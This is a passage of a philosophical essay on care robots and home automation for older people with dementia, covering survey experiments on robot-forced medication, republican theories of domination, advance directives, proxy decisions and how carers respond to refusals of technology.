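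The first result was also sensitive to the choice of questions. In a master's thesis, *Do Cute Nursing Robots Get a Free Pass?*, Lukin (2020) analysed answers from what appear to be the same 135 people, using 16 questions instead of ten, and found that the combined effect of robot and force was only "leaning towards significance". The larger online experiments are therefore better evidence. In a second study, with 214 participants, Lukin found no direct effect of how cute the robot's face was.

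*Ethics 4.0* adapted the story for 524 participants, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese. In this version Lena looks after a patient at home who has no cognitive problems and refuses a drug because it is unpleasant. Lena describes either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. She then either respects the refusal or says she doesn't accept it and the patient will have to take the drug. Participants again preferred a nurse who respected the refusal, rating her moral acceptability at 5.16 out of 7 on average, against 4.54 for one who insisted. But they rated the robot and the human about equally, and insisting did not lower the robot's rating more than the human's.

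The sample was large enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect about as big as the smallest in the Finnish team's experiments, so the study is not very likely to have missed one through bad luck. A more important difference between the stories is that the Lena who insists uses only words, whereas the Finnish Lena uses force. People may object to a robot that uses force on a patient but not to one that argues. Even the human nurse in this version follows instructions from an AI system, which may have made the two nurses seem more alike. The researchers recruited volunteers through social networks and acquaintances, and 70% of the participants were women.

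If force explains the difference, the results do not fit Ho's account very well. He thinks the human-relative reason most clearly supports mild responses, such as asking Jane a second time, so on his account the human should have had an advantage when Lena only argued.

*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) describes the Finnish result as part of an "asymmetry effect", in which people object to some decisions by machines but not to others. In another example, two drunk people cause a boat accident that leaves them and an innocent victim in the water. People condemn a rescue robot that saves the two drunks, but they accept either choice from a human lifeguard. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) reports a study in which participants read descriptions and watched short videos of four kinds of robot, which deliver supplies, lift patients, monitor vital signs or help people to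 move. It complements the experiments on forced medication by examining how acceptance varies with the task and the risk.

### What the ratings can show about permissibility

The University of Helsinki press release *Can robots have morals?* states that people accept it when human nurses decide on forced medication. The experiments support the weaker claim that people disapprove less when a nurse makes this decision than when a robot does. Forcing the drug on a patient who has capacity is normally wrong whoever does it, even if people rate the human's decision higher. The story used in the Finnish experiments does not establish whether the patient has capacity, which could determine whether forced medication is permissible.

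The rating scale also measures more than permissibility. It averages participants' answers about whether the nurse's conduct was necessary and morally right with their answers about whether it was insensitive or inhumane. Participants could have given a forceful robot a low score because it seemed cold, even if they thought it had as much right to act as the human nurse.

People's judgments can also depend on facts that have no bearing on whether the act was right. In the Helsinki library, participants rated the nurse's decision lower if the patient died the next day, although the story did not link the death to the drug. According to the press release, they also held the human nurse more responsible than the robot for the death.

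Ho's argument rests partly on his sense that a rescue by Rachel would be less awful, and the Finnish experiments suggest that many people would share that sense. They do not show that his explanation is correct, because Laakasuo and colleagues did not vary whether the nurse cared about the patient. They also did not ask anyone to compare the two nurses, and a participant who did might decide that both should follow the same rule.

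In *Ethics 4.0*, participants gave the human nurse 4.44 out of 7 for moral responsibility and the robot 3.30, whether or not it respected the refusal. Two thirds of the Finnish residents held the supervising doctor or the robot's programmer responsible, but many were unsure who was ultimately to blame. Their uncertainty is a good reason to tell a patient like María in advance which person is responsible for what the robot does and owes her an explanation.

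Lay judgments are most useful as evidence of what an intervention would be like for the patient. If being medicated by a robot frightens people more than being medicated by a human carer, that fear is a harm, and a care home has to take it into account even if the fear seems unreasonable. The absence of fear is harder to interpret. A few of the Finnish residents who needed the most care reacted less strongly than the others and supposed that they would get used to anything. If María stops objecting to the robot after ten years, she may have given up rather than come to accept it.

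## Control over someone's surroundings, and the power it gives

Matthew could lock María's front door from his phone at any moment, and the company could change her system's settings overnight. María could not stop either of them. Republican political philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic, think this power wrongs her even if nobody ever uses it. Someone who only counted interferences would find nothing wrong with a year in which the system never kept a door shut, blocked a call or refused an order.

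### The kind master

Republicans usually illustrate domination with a slave whose master is kind and lets him do as he likes. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, follows the Romans in calling such a slave unfree, because he can do what he wants only while his master is willing. Republicans define freedom as the absence of domination, or non-domination. O'Shea, in *Disability and Domination*, writes that even an unused power can cause fearful uncertainty about whether the person who holds it will stay kind, and servility towards that person.

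On Pettit's account, people interfere with someone's choice by removing an option, replacing it with another (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. They dominate her in that choice if they can interfere more or less at will. Domination becomes clearly objectionable when it affects her basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in her society. Pettit's examples include managing one's own affairs, communicating with others and moving house. A system that controls María's locks, medicines, calls and visitors affects several of these.

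Pettit's test is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason to be afraid or deferential because of the other's power. This does not require complete protection, since trivial penalties may not matter and social pressure is sometimes enough to restrain powerful people. María cannot look her son in the eye in this way if she has to stay on good terms with him to keep her own front door unlocked.

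Pettit thinks organisations can have wills of their own, so on his view the company can dominate her too. His opponent Niko Kolodny holds that the main wrong in such cases is inferiority to another person, and that nobody can be inferior to an organisation in this sense. Kolodny's account would therefore help less with the company than with Matthew.

It is harder to say whether the machine itself could dominate María. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) concludes from Pettit's standard that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate citizens who could not effectively contest its decisions. But Pettit also requires a dominator to know about its power, and a home system may not know that it has any. The same requirement has an odd result for Matthew. If his app can lock the door but he has never noticed the button, he does not yet dominate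 his mother in this respect. He would begin to do so when he learned about the button, even though nothing in her house had changed.

Critics reply that a power nobody is likely to use hardly makes anyone unfree. One of them, Kramer, gives the example of a gentle giant who could tyrannise a community but dislikes interfering so much that he goes to live in a cave. O'Shea answers that a person who depends on care often cannot be sure how gentle her carer is, so she may be afraid anyway.

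The critics' point also gets weaker over time. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that Matthew will lock María in on any given day, independent of other days. The chance that he does so at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 97%. If the daily chance is one in 100,000, the ten-year chance is about 4%. Someone who cares only about likely interference would therefore have to be extremely sure that Matthew won't lock María in on any given day.

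Others define domination differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, theorists disagree about which unjust power relations most need explaining. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines domination as using one's power to make someone serve one's own goals, without regard for her idea of a good life. By that definition, a company that steered María towards its own products would be dominating her, but a devoted son who could lock her in and never did would not.

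### Arranging Barry's house

Carter (2021), in *The Indirect Approach*, asks whether anyone can care for a person with dementia without dominating them. She uses Pettit's earlier definition of domination as the capacity to interfere in someone's choices with impunity and without tracking their interests. A carer may therefore interfere only if the interference reliably tracks the person's interests and somebody can hold the carer to account. By interests, Carter means those that come from the person's own values rather than from an outsider's view of what is good for them.

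Her example is Barry, a retired teacher. His brother finds him unshaven and in dirty clothes, with expired food in the fridge and the gas on, and Barry explains that his job has been tiring lately. A carer could wash and dress him every morning, do his shopping and cooking, and take over the cleaning. Barry would be clean, fed and safe, but Carter sees three drawbacks:

1. He may find it harder to make his wishes known. If the carer washes him quickly, she may finish before he has worked out what he dislikes about it, and if she cooks when he is not there, he may never get the chance to object.
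2. He may decline faster, because mental and physical activity helps people with dementia to keep their abilities.
3. As he declines, he becomes less able to remember the carer's earlier lapses, judge her work or ask for someone else.

Carter therefore thinks carers should first try changing Barry's surroundings so that he can look after himself. They could put his clean clothes where he will see them and leave notes reminding him to check the gas. If he really believes he is still teaching, they might install a bell that marks the end of class and the start of lunch, though this raises the question of deception. They should step in directly only if these changes fail.

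Technology can help in the same way if it responds to what Barry wants. A reminder does this, but Carter thinks a smart fridge that orders Barry's food intervenes as directly as a carer who buys it. By that standard, much of what María's system does is also direct intervention.

Carter acknowledges that shaping someone's environment would be infantilising or objectionably paternalistic in other cases. She does not say why, but her argument suggests a reason. If a forty-year-old keeps leaving the gas on, his brother can tell him, and he can decide what to do about it. Rearranging his kitchen without telling him would bypass his ability to decide. Barry's brother, though, has already tried talking to him without success. Shaping María's surroundings would be wrong in her first year with the robot if her judgement is still sound, even if it might suit her well in her tenth.

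People also find it harder to object to how their surroundings are arranged than to what a carer does to them. Barry can push away a carer who washes him roughly, but he is unlikely to protest about where somebody has put his wardrobe. So Carter's first drawback applies to her own method whenever the person doesn't know that someone has arranged their surroundings. Barry's protection then depends mainly on other people checking what his carers do.

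### What ten years add

A carer might rearrange Barry's clothes in an afternoon, but a system that runs María's home can change what she is able to do every day for ten years. It also keeps collecting information that others can use. Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024), in *Social Assistive Robotics*, warn that such data could expose older people to more paternalistic interference from doctors and relatives. They borrow the name "Big Mother" for systems that monitor and control people's homes under the guise of care.

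María can lose options without noticing. If the system stops putting through calls from an old friend because Matthew thinks he upsets her, she may conclude that the friend has lost interest. Pettit accepts that people can suffer domination without knowing it. Even if she found out, she probably wouldn't go to court over a blocked call. O'Shea uses the term "micro-domination" for the power to impose decisions that are each too minor to contest in a court or tribunal but together have a major effect on someone's life.

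Skills also fade when people stop using them. Pareto and Coeckelbergh mention the risk that someone who can eat alone will lose that ability if a robot starts feeding them. Carter makes a similar claim about carers, citing a 2014 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that mental and physical activities delay cognitive decline in people with dementia. The study supports the general worry, but it does not show how much ability María would lose if a machine did her shopping.

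People often adjust their wants to what they can get, and philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. Pareto and Coeckelbergh imagine an older person who accepts a robot only because it seems better than nothing. If María sincerely said after ten years that she liked her life with the system, this would be weak evidence that the arrangement was good for her. Her preferences could adapt even to an ordinary lock, without any machine learning or manipulation. The idea is easy to abuse, though, because anyone who dislikes her choices can call them adaptive. A fairer test would be to give her back an option for a while, help her use it, and see whether she takes it.

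Leaving the system also becomes harder over time. Pareto and Coeckelbergh compare robots in care homes with mobile phones, which people now need for much of their work and healthcare. By María's tenth year with the system, her landline may be gone, her door may have no keyhole, and the agency that once offered her a nurse may have closed her file. She could still switch the system off, but doing so would be dangerous with nothing to replace it.

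Fewer people may also see how she is living. A machine that fetches, feeds and monitors gives others fewer reasons to come, and a video link lets relatives talk to her from their own homes. There may then be nobody in the room to notice if something goes wrong.

Most of this is argument rather than measurement. Pareto and Coeckelbergh describe their examples as hypothetical and say that detailed empirical cases are lacking, partly because these robots are still in pilot stages. Some of the same problems occur in care homes run by people, which makes the predictions more plausible, but none of these writers claims to have measured how strong the effects are after ten years in a home run by a machine.

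### A dystopia with happy residents

Sparrow's objection to robot care would apply even if nobody abused their power. *Robots in aged care* (Sparrow, 2015) describes an imaginary nursing home in a long windowless building between two factories. Nobody but the residents has set foot in it for five years. Beds lift the residents out, wheelchairs take them to meals, and a machine that resembles both an octopus and a car wash bathes them. Medical staff in an Indian call centre treat them through one robot, and relatives visit through another. The residents laugh and chat with robot companions and seem happy.

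He calls this a dystopia, even if the residents are happier than they would be with stressed and sometimes rude human staff. His argument has five steps:

1. Happiness is not enough for a good life. Strapping people to their beds and keeping them on morphine would be a bad way to care for them, however happy it made them.
2. Getting what one wants is not enough either, because some desires are trivial or harmful, and people lower their ambitions to suit their circumstances.
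3. How well someone's life goes therefore depends on objective goods, such as health, friendship and freedom from pain.
4. Two of these goods are recognition and respect. People enjoy recognition when others acknowledge them as particular individuals and valued members of a community. They enjoy respect when others give their ends equal weight.
5. Only relationships between human beings can provide these goods. Robots might convince the residents that they recognise and respect them, but the residents would be mistaken, and worse off whether or not they knew it.

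Someone who thinks that only happiness matters will reject the later steps, but will have to respond to the point about morphine. A more practical reply is that the argument counts against replacing human carers with robots, but not against using robots alongside them. Many roboticists say they want to help human carers rather than replace them.

Sparrow considers this naive at best. He says that private providers in Australia have a record of cutting services to the legal minimum, and that public and charitable providers have to compete with them. Besides, robots can make up for a shortage of carers only if they do some of the carers' work. Sparrow's prediction is about budgets, and a government could prevent the outcome by requiring a minimum amount of human contact.

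Sparrow also expected robots to reach institutions long before private homes, because homes are cluttered and the machines are expensive. That was reasonable for robots that lift people, but voice assistants and smart locks are cheap and don't need to move around. He thinks that older people at home with only robots for company could be just as badly off as the residents of his imaginary building.

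He concedes that people may genuinely prefer robots, either for intimate tasks such as bathing or because a robot lets them stay at home. If others honour such a choice, they show the person respect, though the robot itself cannot. But he limits this concession in three ways:

- She still loses recognition, and may be worse off overall despite getting what she chose.
- She can choose only from the options she has. If a society invests in robots rather than in carers' wages, her alternative may be to go without help.
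- The robot's designers have already decided which activities and goals it will support, and they are usually far more powerful than she is.

María's limited options are a good reason not to use her agreement as an excuse for closing the alternatives. They don't justify overruling her, because people with poor options are still entitled to choose among them.

Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019), in *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care*, are less pessimistic. They distinguish two aspects of dignity. Everyone has an equal moral standing that nobody can take away, but how far people live in dignity depends on their own conduct, how others treat them and the conditions they live in. Others can violate a person's dignity by harming them, or neglect it by leaving their needs unmet. A robot that washes and feeds María competently need not violate her dignity, but if it is her only company, her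 need for human contact goes unmet. Laitinen and colleagues think the lack of human contact in her care may matter less if she has plenty elsewhere. Their verdict on robotic care is "it depends", mainly on institutions and culture, and they did not set out to test it.

### When the carer is the master

Human carers can dominate people too. O'Shea quotes Darby Penney, a former psychiatric patient, who felt that most of the interference concerned everyday things such as when to eat, when to use the telephone and whom to spend time with. He also cites a review of studies in which people with cognitive disabilities in residential care sometimes reported being at the mercy of staff moods. Laitinen and colleagues point out that loneliness is already a serious problem in assisted living, where an old woman may sit alone without even a robot for company while a busy nurse brings and collects her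 tray.

A machine can free people from some of this. Residents in Pirhonen's research said that a walker let them go to the bathroom without staff help. Laitinen and colleagues suggest that robots could let residents manage more tasks without asking anyone. This is a strong reply to the republicans because it relies on their own standard. A resident who must ask a nurse every time she needs the toilet depends on the nurse's goodwill, and a walker removes that dependence even if the nurse is no kinder than before.

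But the walker frees her because she decides where it goes. Pareto and Coeckelbergh imagine a care home where a robot dresses the residents every day to suit the timetable. The residents have no say in when or whether to use the robot, so the staff have as much power over them as before. María's electronic lock is worse in this respect because it gives Matthew a power over her that he could not otherwise have from several hours away.

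Machines might also reduce domination by being predictable. O'Shea reports that some republicans think power does not dominate anyone if publicly known rules reliably constrain it, because people can then plan around it and gain nothing from flattery. Flattery has no effect on a medication robot, and the robot will not punish María for being rude. However, if the company can rewrite the rules overnight, the rules constrain María more than they constrain the company. O'Shea also warns that rigid rules leave too little room for judgement about particular cases.

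The philosopher Marilyn Friedman objects more broadly that all care involves power, because anyone who can help a person up the stairs can also throw her down them, and that the state would have to police every home to remove that power. O'Shea replies that non-domination can be an important goal without outweighing all other goods, such as the benefits of care. Carter compares carers with schoolteachers, whom societies already vet and monitor, and thinks regular contact with outsiders could protect people without constant surveillance.

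### Checks that would remove domination

A promise from Matthew to use the lock responsibly would not be enough, because he could break it whenever he liked. According to *Digital Domination* (2025), free people have "antipower", which lets them exercise power in return over those who govern their lives. In *A Life of One's Own*, De Wispelaere and Casassas (2014) propose three rights to protect disabled citizens' republican freedom: social participation, opportunities for civic contribution, and democratic contestation.

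In María's house, these ideas would require something like the following:

- **Contestation.** María can object to any setting, and someone other than Matthew or the company must respond within a fixed time. O'Shea suggests small forums where care-home residents can challenge local rules, and wants people with psychological impairments to sit on review bodies. María lives alone, so somebody would have to set up a panel for people in her position.
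- **Outside review.** An independent person regularly examines the settings and the log, visits María, and can reverse what the family or the company has done. Nobody can give the system a new power over her without this person's agreement.
- **A real way out.** The house keeps ordinary keys and a telephone that works without the system, and human carers are available to take over. Nobody disguises the way to leave. A week without the system each year, if María agrees, would show whether she could still manage with human help and which arrangement she preferred.
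- **Consequences.** Carter thinks small penalties are enough for small lapses, such as having to explain oneself to a superior or attend more training. For the company, the reviewer would need the power to suspend a function.

Outside review matters most in later years, because people can contest their treatment only if they notice a problem and are willing to complain. O'Shea points out that they may be too resigned or too unsure of themselves, or may have come to see their treatment as normal. In her tenth year, María may no longer remember a friend, and so may not notice that the friend's calls have stopped.

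These checks would not rule out paternalism. O'Shea discusses a woman with dementia who walked out of her nursing home and was nearly run over. He wants the staff to follow a lawful and public process that takes account of what other people with dementia say. The staff would ask for her view, and she could demand a review in the home, with a judge available for serious restrictions. They might still decide to keep her in. The process would restrain their power over her, but they would still need to justify that decision.

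María may also refuse the visits meant to protect her. Carter accepts that preventing domination might make it unjust for families to keep elderly relatives away from all professional contact, but María turned the nurse away herself. A reviewer who came in anyway would be overriding María to protect her from Matthew and the company. It would be better for Matthew and the company to lose remote control of the locks if no independent person has seen María for, say, three months. She could then keep refusing visitors without anyone else being able to lock her door from outside.

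## Consent over years of care, as capacity changes

Suppose Matthew had persuaded María to accept the robot before he installed it, and she had signed a consent form. Her judgement was sound at the time, and the robot did little except watch for falls and send alerts. In her tenth year of care, the company still has her signature on file, but the system now controls her locks, medicines, calls and visitors.

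### What one signature leaves out

The company can add functions through software updates, and some machines also change as they learn. Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, conclude that someone who consents to such a device now may not have consented to what it does later. They add that shops sell some of these devices directly to the public, so the only consent may be a click on terms of service that hardly anyone reads. If Matthew sets up the system on his own phone, María won't see the terms.

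The philosopher Iris Loosman discusses a similar problem with health apps in a chapter of Haltaufderheide, Hovemann and Vollmann's *Aging between Participation and Simulation* (2020). She imagines a doctor who gives a patient a book of terms and conditions, leaves the room and waits for a signature. If the patient later found that the procedure interfered with her favourite hobby, "but you consented" would be a poor answer. Loosman would let people start using an app after a small decision, and ask them about its more complex functions once they have some experience of it. She thinks the app should ask again when its methods or the user's goals change. She accepts that people may stop reading requests if they get too many, and thinks each one should come with real help in understanding it. On this approach, Matthew would ask María about the locks only when he wanted to connect them, by which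 time she would know what it is like to live with the alerts.

Her capacity may also vary from day to day. Suppose María can decide about a night lock on 60% of days, independently of how she was the day before. An assessor who visits once has a 40% chance of finding her unable to decide. An assessor who visits on three separate days has a 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, chance of meeting her on at least one good day. Several visits would therefore often let María decide for herself. But the assessor must not keep coming back until she says yes, so a yes needs checking on another good day as much as a no does.

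Even on a good day, María may not be free to refuse. In another chapter of the same book, Palmdorf and Dockweiler describe people with dementia who might accept a GPS tracker mainly to reassure their relatives. A care service may also organise its work around a technology, so that anyone who turns it down gets worse care. By María's tenth year, when it would be dangerous to switch the system off, her continued use of it is weak evidence that she agrees to it.

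### Agreeing to the machine and agreeing to its acts

It would be absurd for the robot to ask María before every movement of its arm. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, think this would burden people and might spoil the interaction. They use the common law on intentional torts (civil wrongs such as battery, trespass and false imprisonment) to work out when a robot does need consent. The examples in this table apply their categories to María.

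| Kind of consent | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual and express | She is willing and says so | María tells the robot to wake her at eight |
| Actual and inferred | She is willing, and her conduct shows it | She holds out her arm for the blood pressure cuff |
| Apparent | She is not willing, but the other party reasonably believes that she is | She keeps still while the robot buttons her coat, though she hates it |
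| Presumed | She has not consented, but would if there were time to ask | The robot catches her as she trips |
| Constructive | The law permits a minor, socially justified act even if she objects | A police officer makes her wait at the scene of an accident |
| Reluctant | She goes along with something she does not really want | She says nothing when the robot stays in the room during a friend's visit |

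María expressly consented to the robot's presence when she signed, but not necessarily to everything it might do. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of a hospital patient whose visitors have brought him cards and a takeaway meal. A cleaner may throw out the empty food containers without asking, but not the cards.

A company that relies on presumed consent for much of the rest needs a special justification, according to Sarathy and colleagues, for example that the contact was minor and customary. A lock that keeps María in all night is neither, and no one can presume that she would agree to something she has already refused. Of the kinds of consent in the table, only constructive consent can apply despite an open objection, and they describe it as rare and controversial. A company that claimed it for the night lock would in effect be admitting that it had overridden her.

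Consent can also come with conditions, and people can withdraw it at any time. María might let the system block calls from salespeople but nobody else. If she says "not yet" when the robot comes to help her undress, it should come back later, but if she says "no", it should abandon the task. Sarathy and colleagues therefore want robots to have a built-in way to suppress even automatic movements when someone's consent changes.

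María could decide once whether the robot lives with her and give it standing permission for routine acts such as reminders. Matthew and the company would need a new decision from her before connecting a lock or sending her information to someone new. This works only for decisions she still has the capacity to make.

### Agreeing one step at a time

Asking María about each function separately has a disadvantage that *A Dilemma for Respecting Autonomy* (Kestigian and London, 2022) identifies in medicine. The paper discusses bridge technologies, which keep a patient alive until a transplant, a recovery or some other next step. Decisions about such treatment are frightening, so patients may prefer to make each one only when it arises. If doctors respect this preference, a patient may lose capacity before anyone knows her values well enough to judge what she would have wanted next. Kestigian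 and London conclude that it is acceptable for a care team to require an advance care plan before treatment begins.

Something similar could easily happen to María. Over several years she might agree to the alerts, the medicine cabinet, the call filter and the lock, and then lose capacity before anyone has asked how she feels about living with all of them. Matthew would have a list of what she had agreed to, but he would not know what would have made her want to stop.

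The comparison is weaker in other ways. Doctors can usually tell a patient on a heart pump what may happen next, but nobody in María's first year could have listed everything her system would do in her tenth. Her plan would have to set limits, such as a rule that nobody may ever listen in her bedroom. It would also be harsh to refuse her a fall alarm because she didn't want to think about dementia. A more proportionate rule would require a plan only before Matthew or the company connected something that could confine her or cut her off from other people.

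### When María pulls at the door

Suppose María did make such a plan. In her third year with the robot, a neighbour with dementia wandered out at night and died of cold. María, whose judgement was still sound, asked Matthew to connect the front door. She wrote that it should stay locked from eight in the evening until six in the morning, even if she later begged to go out. In her tenth year she pulls at the handle most evenings and sometimes cries.

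The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who defined paternalism) argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that earlier instructions can bind in a case like this. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal or avoiding pain, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes her life a good one. One reason to respect people's choices is that they usually know what is best for them. Dworkin preferred another reason, that they are entitled to shape their lives by their own values. Someone with severe dementia can no longer do this because she can't see her life as a whole, but Dworkin argued that others should respect what she decided earlier. He called this precedent autonomy.

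His main example was Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He imagined that, while well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. In his view, doctors who treated her anyway would violate her autonomy, though they might still have good reasons to treat her.

For Dworkin, much would depend on why María wrote her instruction. If she could not bear the thought of Matthew finding her dead in the street, she was expressing a critical interest, and her tears at the door would not cancel it. If she was only afraid of the cold, her interest was experiential, and her misery now counts directly against locking the door. Matthew may not know which reason she had unless he asked her at the time.

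Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, replied in "Dworkin on Dementia" (1995). She doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives an overall shape. People who write instructions about dementia also know little about what it will be like, and once they lose capacity they cannot revise those instructions in light of experience. On some theories of personal identity, the later patient may not be the same person who signed. Dresser thought decisions should put the patient's present interests first.

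When María agreed to the locked door, she had never spent an evening behind one. She may have pictured herself asleep in bed, not standing in the hall in her coat. Dresser's view implies that Matthew has to justify the lock by what it does for her now, and that he should look for something that distresses her less. It does not imply that the door should always open, since she could still freeze to death outside.

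In "Respecting the Margins of Agency" (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska rejected Dworkin's account of what dementia takes away. She argued that autonomy requires the capacity to value, and that many people keep this capacity after they have lost their grasp of their lives as a whole. A person may not mind losing a mere desire, but someone who values a thing thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and her self-respect may depend on it. She may be unable to work out how to act on her values, but others can help her do that. Jaworska's argument does not challenge Dworkin's conclusion about patients who can no longer value anything.

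If María is just restless when she pulls at the door, the pulling has no special authority under Jaworska's argument. But she might say that a friend is ill and that she would be ashamed not to visit. Even if the friend died years ago, María may still be expressing a value she has held all her life. A carer could walk with her for a while or help her write to the friend's family. Locking the door or leaving it open would not give her that help, and someone has to talk to her to find out what she values.

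Carter (2022) argues in *Advance Directives* that such cases depend on determining authenticity, and that others should overrule a directive in a significant range of them. She contrasts this with the view of Dan Brock, who would uphold directives out of respect for autonomy. Authenticity might favour María's attempt to leave over her earlier request for a lock. She lived alone for years, hated the idea of being watched and sent the nurse away, so trying to leave is arguably more like her.

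*How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* (Nordgren, 2017) quotes the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' view that neither past nor present wishes automatically take precedence. Which should prevail depends on how strong the wishes are, how important the decision is and how much distress it causes.

This is vague, but it suits decisions about a door better than decisions about life-saving treatment. Margo's doctors could not undo letting her die, whereas Matthew faces the same question every evening and can try different answers. María's instruction is also unusual because it gives other people power over her, and Matthew gains peace of mind from it. Her old instruction is a good reason to have the lock available, but it isn't enough on its own to justify keeping the door shut while she is crying in front of it. Whether the law would accept her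 advance agreement to confinement is a separate question.

### Directives and proxies

Wangmo and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors, nurses, managers and researchers in Switzerland, Germany and Italy who worked on dementia or the care of older people. Most favoured advance directives that cover technology. One interviewee said that a healthy person could decide now whether she would rather get lost in the forest for good or be glad if somebody found her.

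The interviewees often thought that a proxy should decide for someone who no longer could, as long as the proxy understood the device and followed what the person would have wished. But one insisted that monitoring was acceptable only if the person had consented, and another thought that caregivers should make most of these decisions because patients do not foresee all the consequences. Participants also pointed out that a patient may later show distress, and proposed that her best interests could then justify withdrawing her earlier consent. One said that a patient's dislike of a robot is also a decision that others must respect, but that the robot may not detect it.

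These are the views of a small group of professionals. Wangmo and colleagues did not interview people with dementia or their families, who might be more or less willing to trust proxies.

A directive about technology is hard to write well. Instructions about a particular device would be out of date within a few years, but if María wrote only that she wanted to be safe, Matthew could use that to justify almost anything. She would do better to name purposes and limits. For example, she could write that others may track her if she has got lost twice, that only her doctor may see the record of her medicines, and that any function she has not mentioned stays off until somebody has consulted her.

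María could also name someone other than the system's main beneficiary as her proxy for decisions about it. Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, argues that proxies should use substituted judgment, guided by the patient's stated wishes, values and best interests. Matthew would find this difficult because he receives the alerts and sleeps better for having them. A friend from María's choir might know her just as well and have less reason to want the alerts on. The friend would still need someone to explain the system, since Wangmo and colleagues warn that these devices are often too complex for proxies to understand what they are agreeing to. A machine's prediction of María's wishes could help the friend decide, but it could not serve as consent on María's behalf.

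### Reading consent from behaviour

Jan Dewing, a nurse and researcher, developed a method called process consent for research with people who have dementia. It has five parts, which translate to María's house roughly as follows:

1. Someone learns from people who know María how she usually looks and behaves when she is content and when she is not.
2. They find out how she makes choices now, and what she can still understand about this one.
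3. They ask for her initial consent in whatever way suits her, for example by showing her the robot instead of describing it.
4. They check again each time, and treat signs of unease as a reason to pause or stop.
5. They tell her carers about anything worrying, and make sure that she is all right afterwards.

A researcher can do all this in an hour's visit, but a robot is there day and night. Its sensors might record María pushing it away, but an independent reviewer, not the company, should judge what the push meant.

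Her behaviour may also be hard to interpret. Suppose she pushes the robot away on 12 mornings out of 30. If she pushed her breakfast away on 11 mornings in the month before the robot arrived, she may just be bad-tempered in the mornings. If she did so only twice, the robot is probably the problem. Palmdorf and Dockweiler point out that behaviour in dementia has many triggers and that some side effects may appear only when the person is alone. María might be frightened at night by a light or sound she does not recognise as part of the system, yet be calm when Matthew visits.

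A trial period would help with Dresser's worry about ignorance, because María could find out what a locked door is like before deciding about it. But the length of the trial matters. Nordgren notes that people with dementia may be particularly anxious about unfamiliar technology, so María's reaction after a week may reflect only how strange the lock seems. If the trial lasts a year, she may have come to depend on the lock by the time she decides.

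María's right to stop would mean little if the lock stayed on until she made the effort to end its use. It should therefore switch off at the end of the trial unless someone decides, after talking to her, that it should stay on. Loosman discusses a related proposal to give consent an expiry date, but fears that renewing it could become a formality.

One of Wangmo and colleagues' interviewees wanted patients to be able to pause round-the-clock tracking whenever they did not want to be observed. María could use such a switch in her first year. People with advanced dementia may no longer be able to use it, so by her tenth year someone else would have to notice that she wanted the tracking off.

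### Eight ways to respond to a refusal

People with dementia often say no to pills, meals and showers, and to technology as well. Nordgren lists eight ways in which care professionals might respond if they do not simply accept the refusal. He arranges them roughly from the gentlest to the most forceful:

1. Personalised information, which means explaining the device at the person's own level without talking down to her.
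2. Rephrasing the question, for example by saying that this is just a test and asking whether she would like to try it.
3. Rational persuasion, such as pointing out that sensors will bring help quickly if she falls.
4. Nudging, for example by presenting fall sensors as standard for everyone who tends to fall.
5. An incentive, such as a box of chocolates from her children if she uses the video screen.
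6. An appeal to authority, such as "doctor's orders".
7. Deception, such as laying a nice new floor without mentioning the fall sensors in it.
8. Coercion, such as making someone with severe dementia wear a GPS tag.

He starts from the view that carers should accept a refusal. They may eventually have to press the person to accept food, medicine and washing, because her survival, health or hygiene depends on them. Carers can also point out that she ate and washed willingly for decades. He wants them to be more restrained about technology, which is usually only a useful supplement to care. Pressure is especially hard to defend if the person or her family has to pay for the device. How much pressure he would accept depends on the technology.

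| Technology | Methods he would consider | Where he draws the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fall detectors | 1 to 4, and probably 5 and 6 | 7 and 8 only in some cases where the person falls very often |
| Mobile alarms with GPS | 1 to 4, and possibly 5 and 6 | Doubts that 7 or 8 could be justified, since someone can go out with the person |
| Video contact with family | 1 to 5 | 6 and 8 would probably fail, and 7 does not apply |
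| Robots | 1 to 4, and maybe 5 and 6 | Carers should avoid 7 and 8 |

He is also wary of GPS alarms that alert carers when someone leaves a set area, because a man may not want his family to know he has gone to the pub.

The list is useful because it gives carers several things to try before force, but its order is less reliable than it looks. Nordgren says the first three methods put no pressure on anyone. Yet if Matthew tells María that the robot is just a test when he does not intend to remove it, he is lying to her, and so using the seventh method rather than the second. Nordgren's objection to tagging people against their will also depends on somebody being free to walk with them, and in María's house usually nobody is.

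Nordgren's test creates a bigger problem over time. In 2017 he regarded robots as largely something for the future, and not as essential to anyone's health. By her tenth year, María gets her medicines from the system and has no other way to call for help. The test would then let carers press her much harder to keep it, even though she needs it mainly because Matthew and the company let everything else lapse. To avoid this, carers should ask whether María would still need the machine if she had reasonable human help.

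### Consent to a machine that looks human

Tamir considers consent essential to the use of humanoid care robots, although they are meant more for company and wellbeing than for treatment. She wants people to learn what the robot is for, what it can do and what risks it brings. Even people with no cognitive impairment may find this difficult because the technology is so new. When a person has dementia, someone has to reassess their capacity over time and ask for their own consent whenever they are able to give it.

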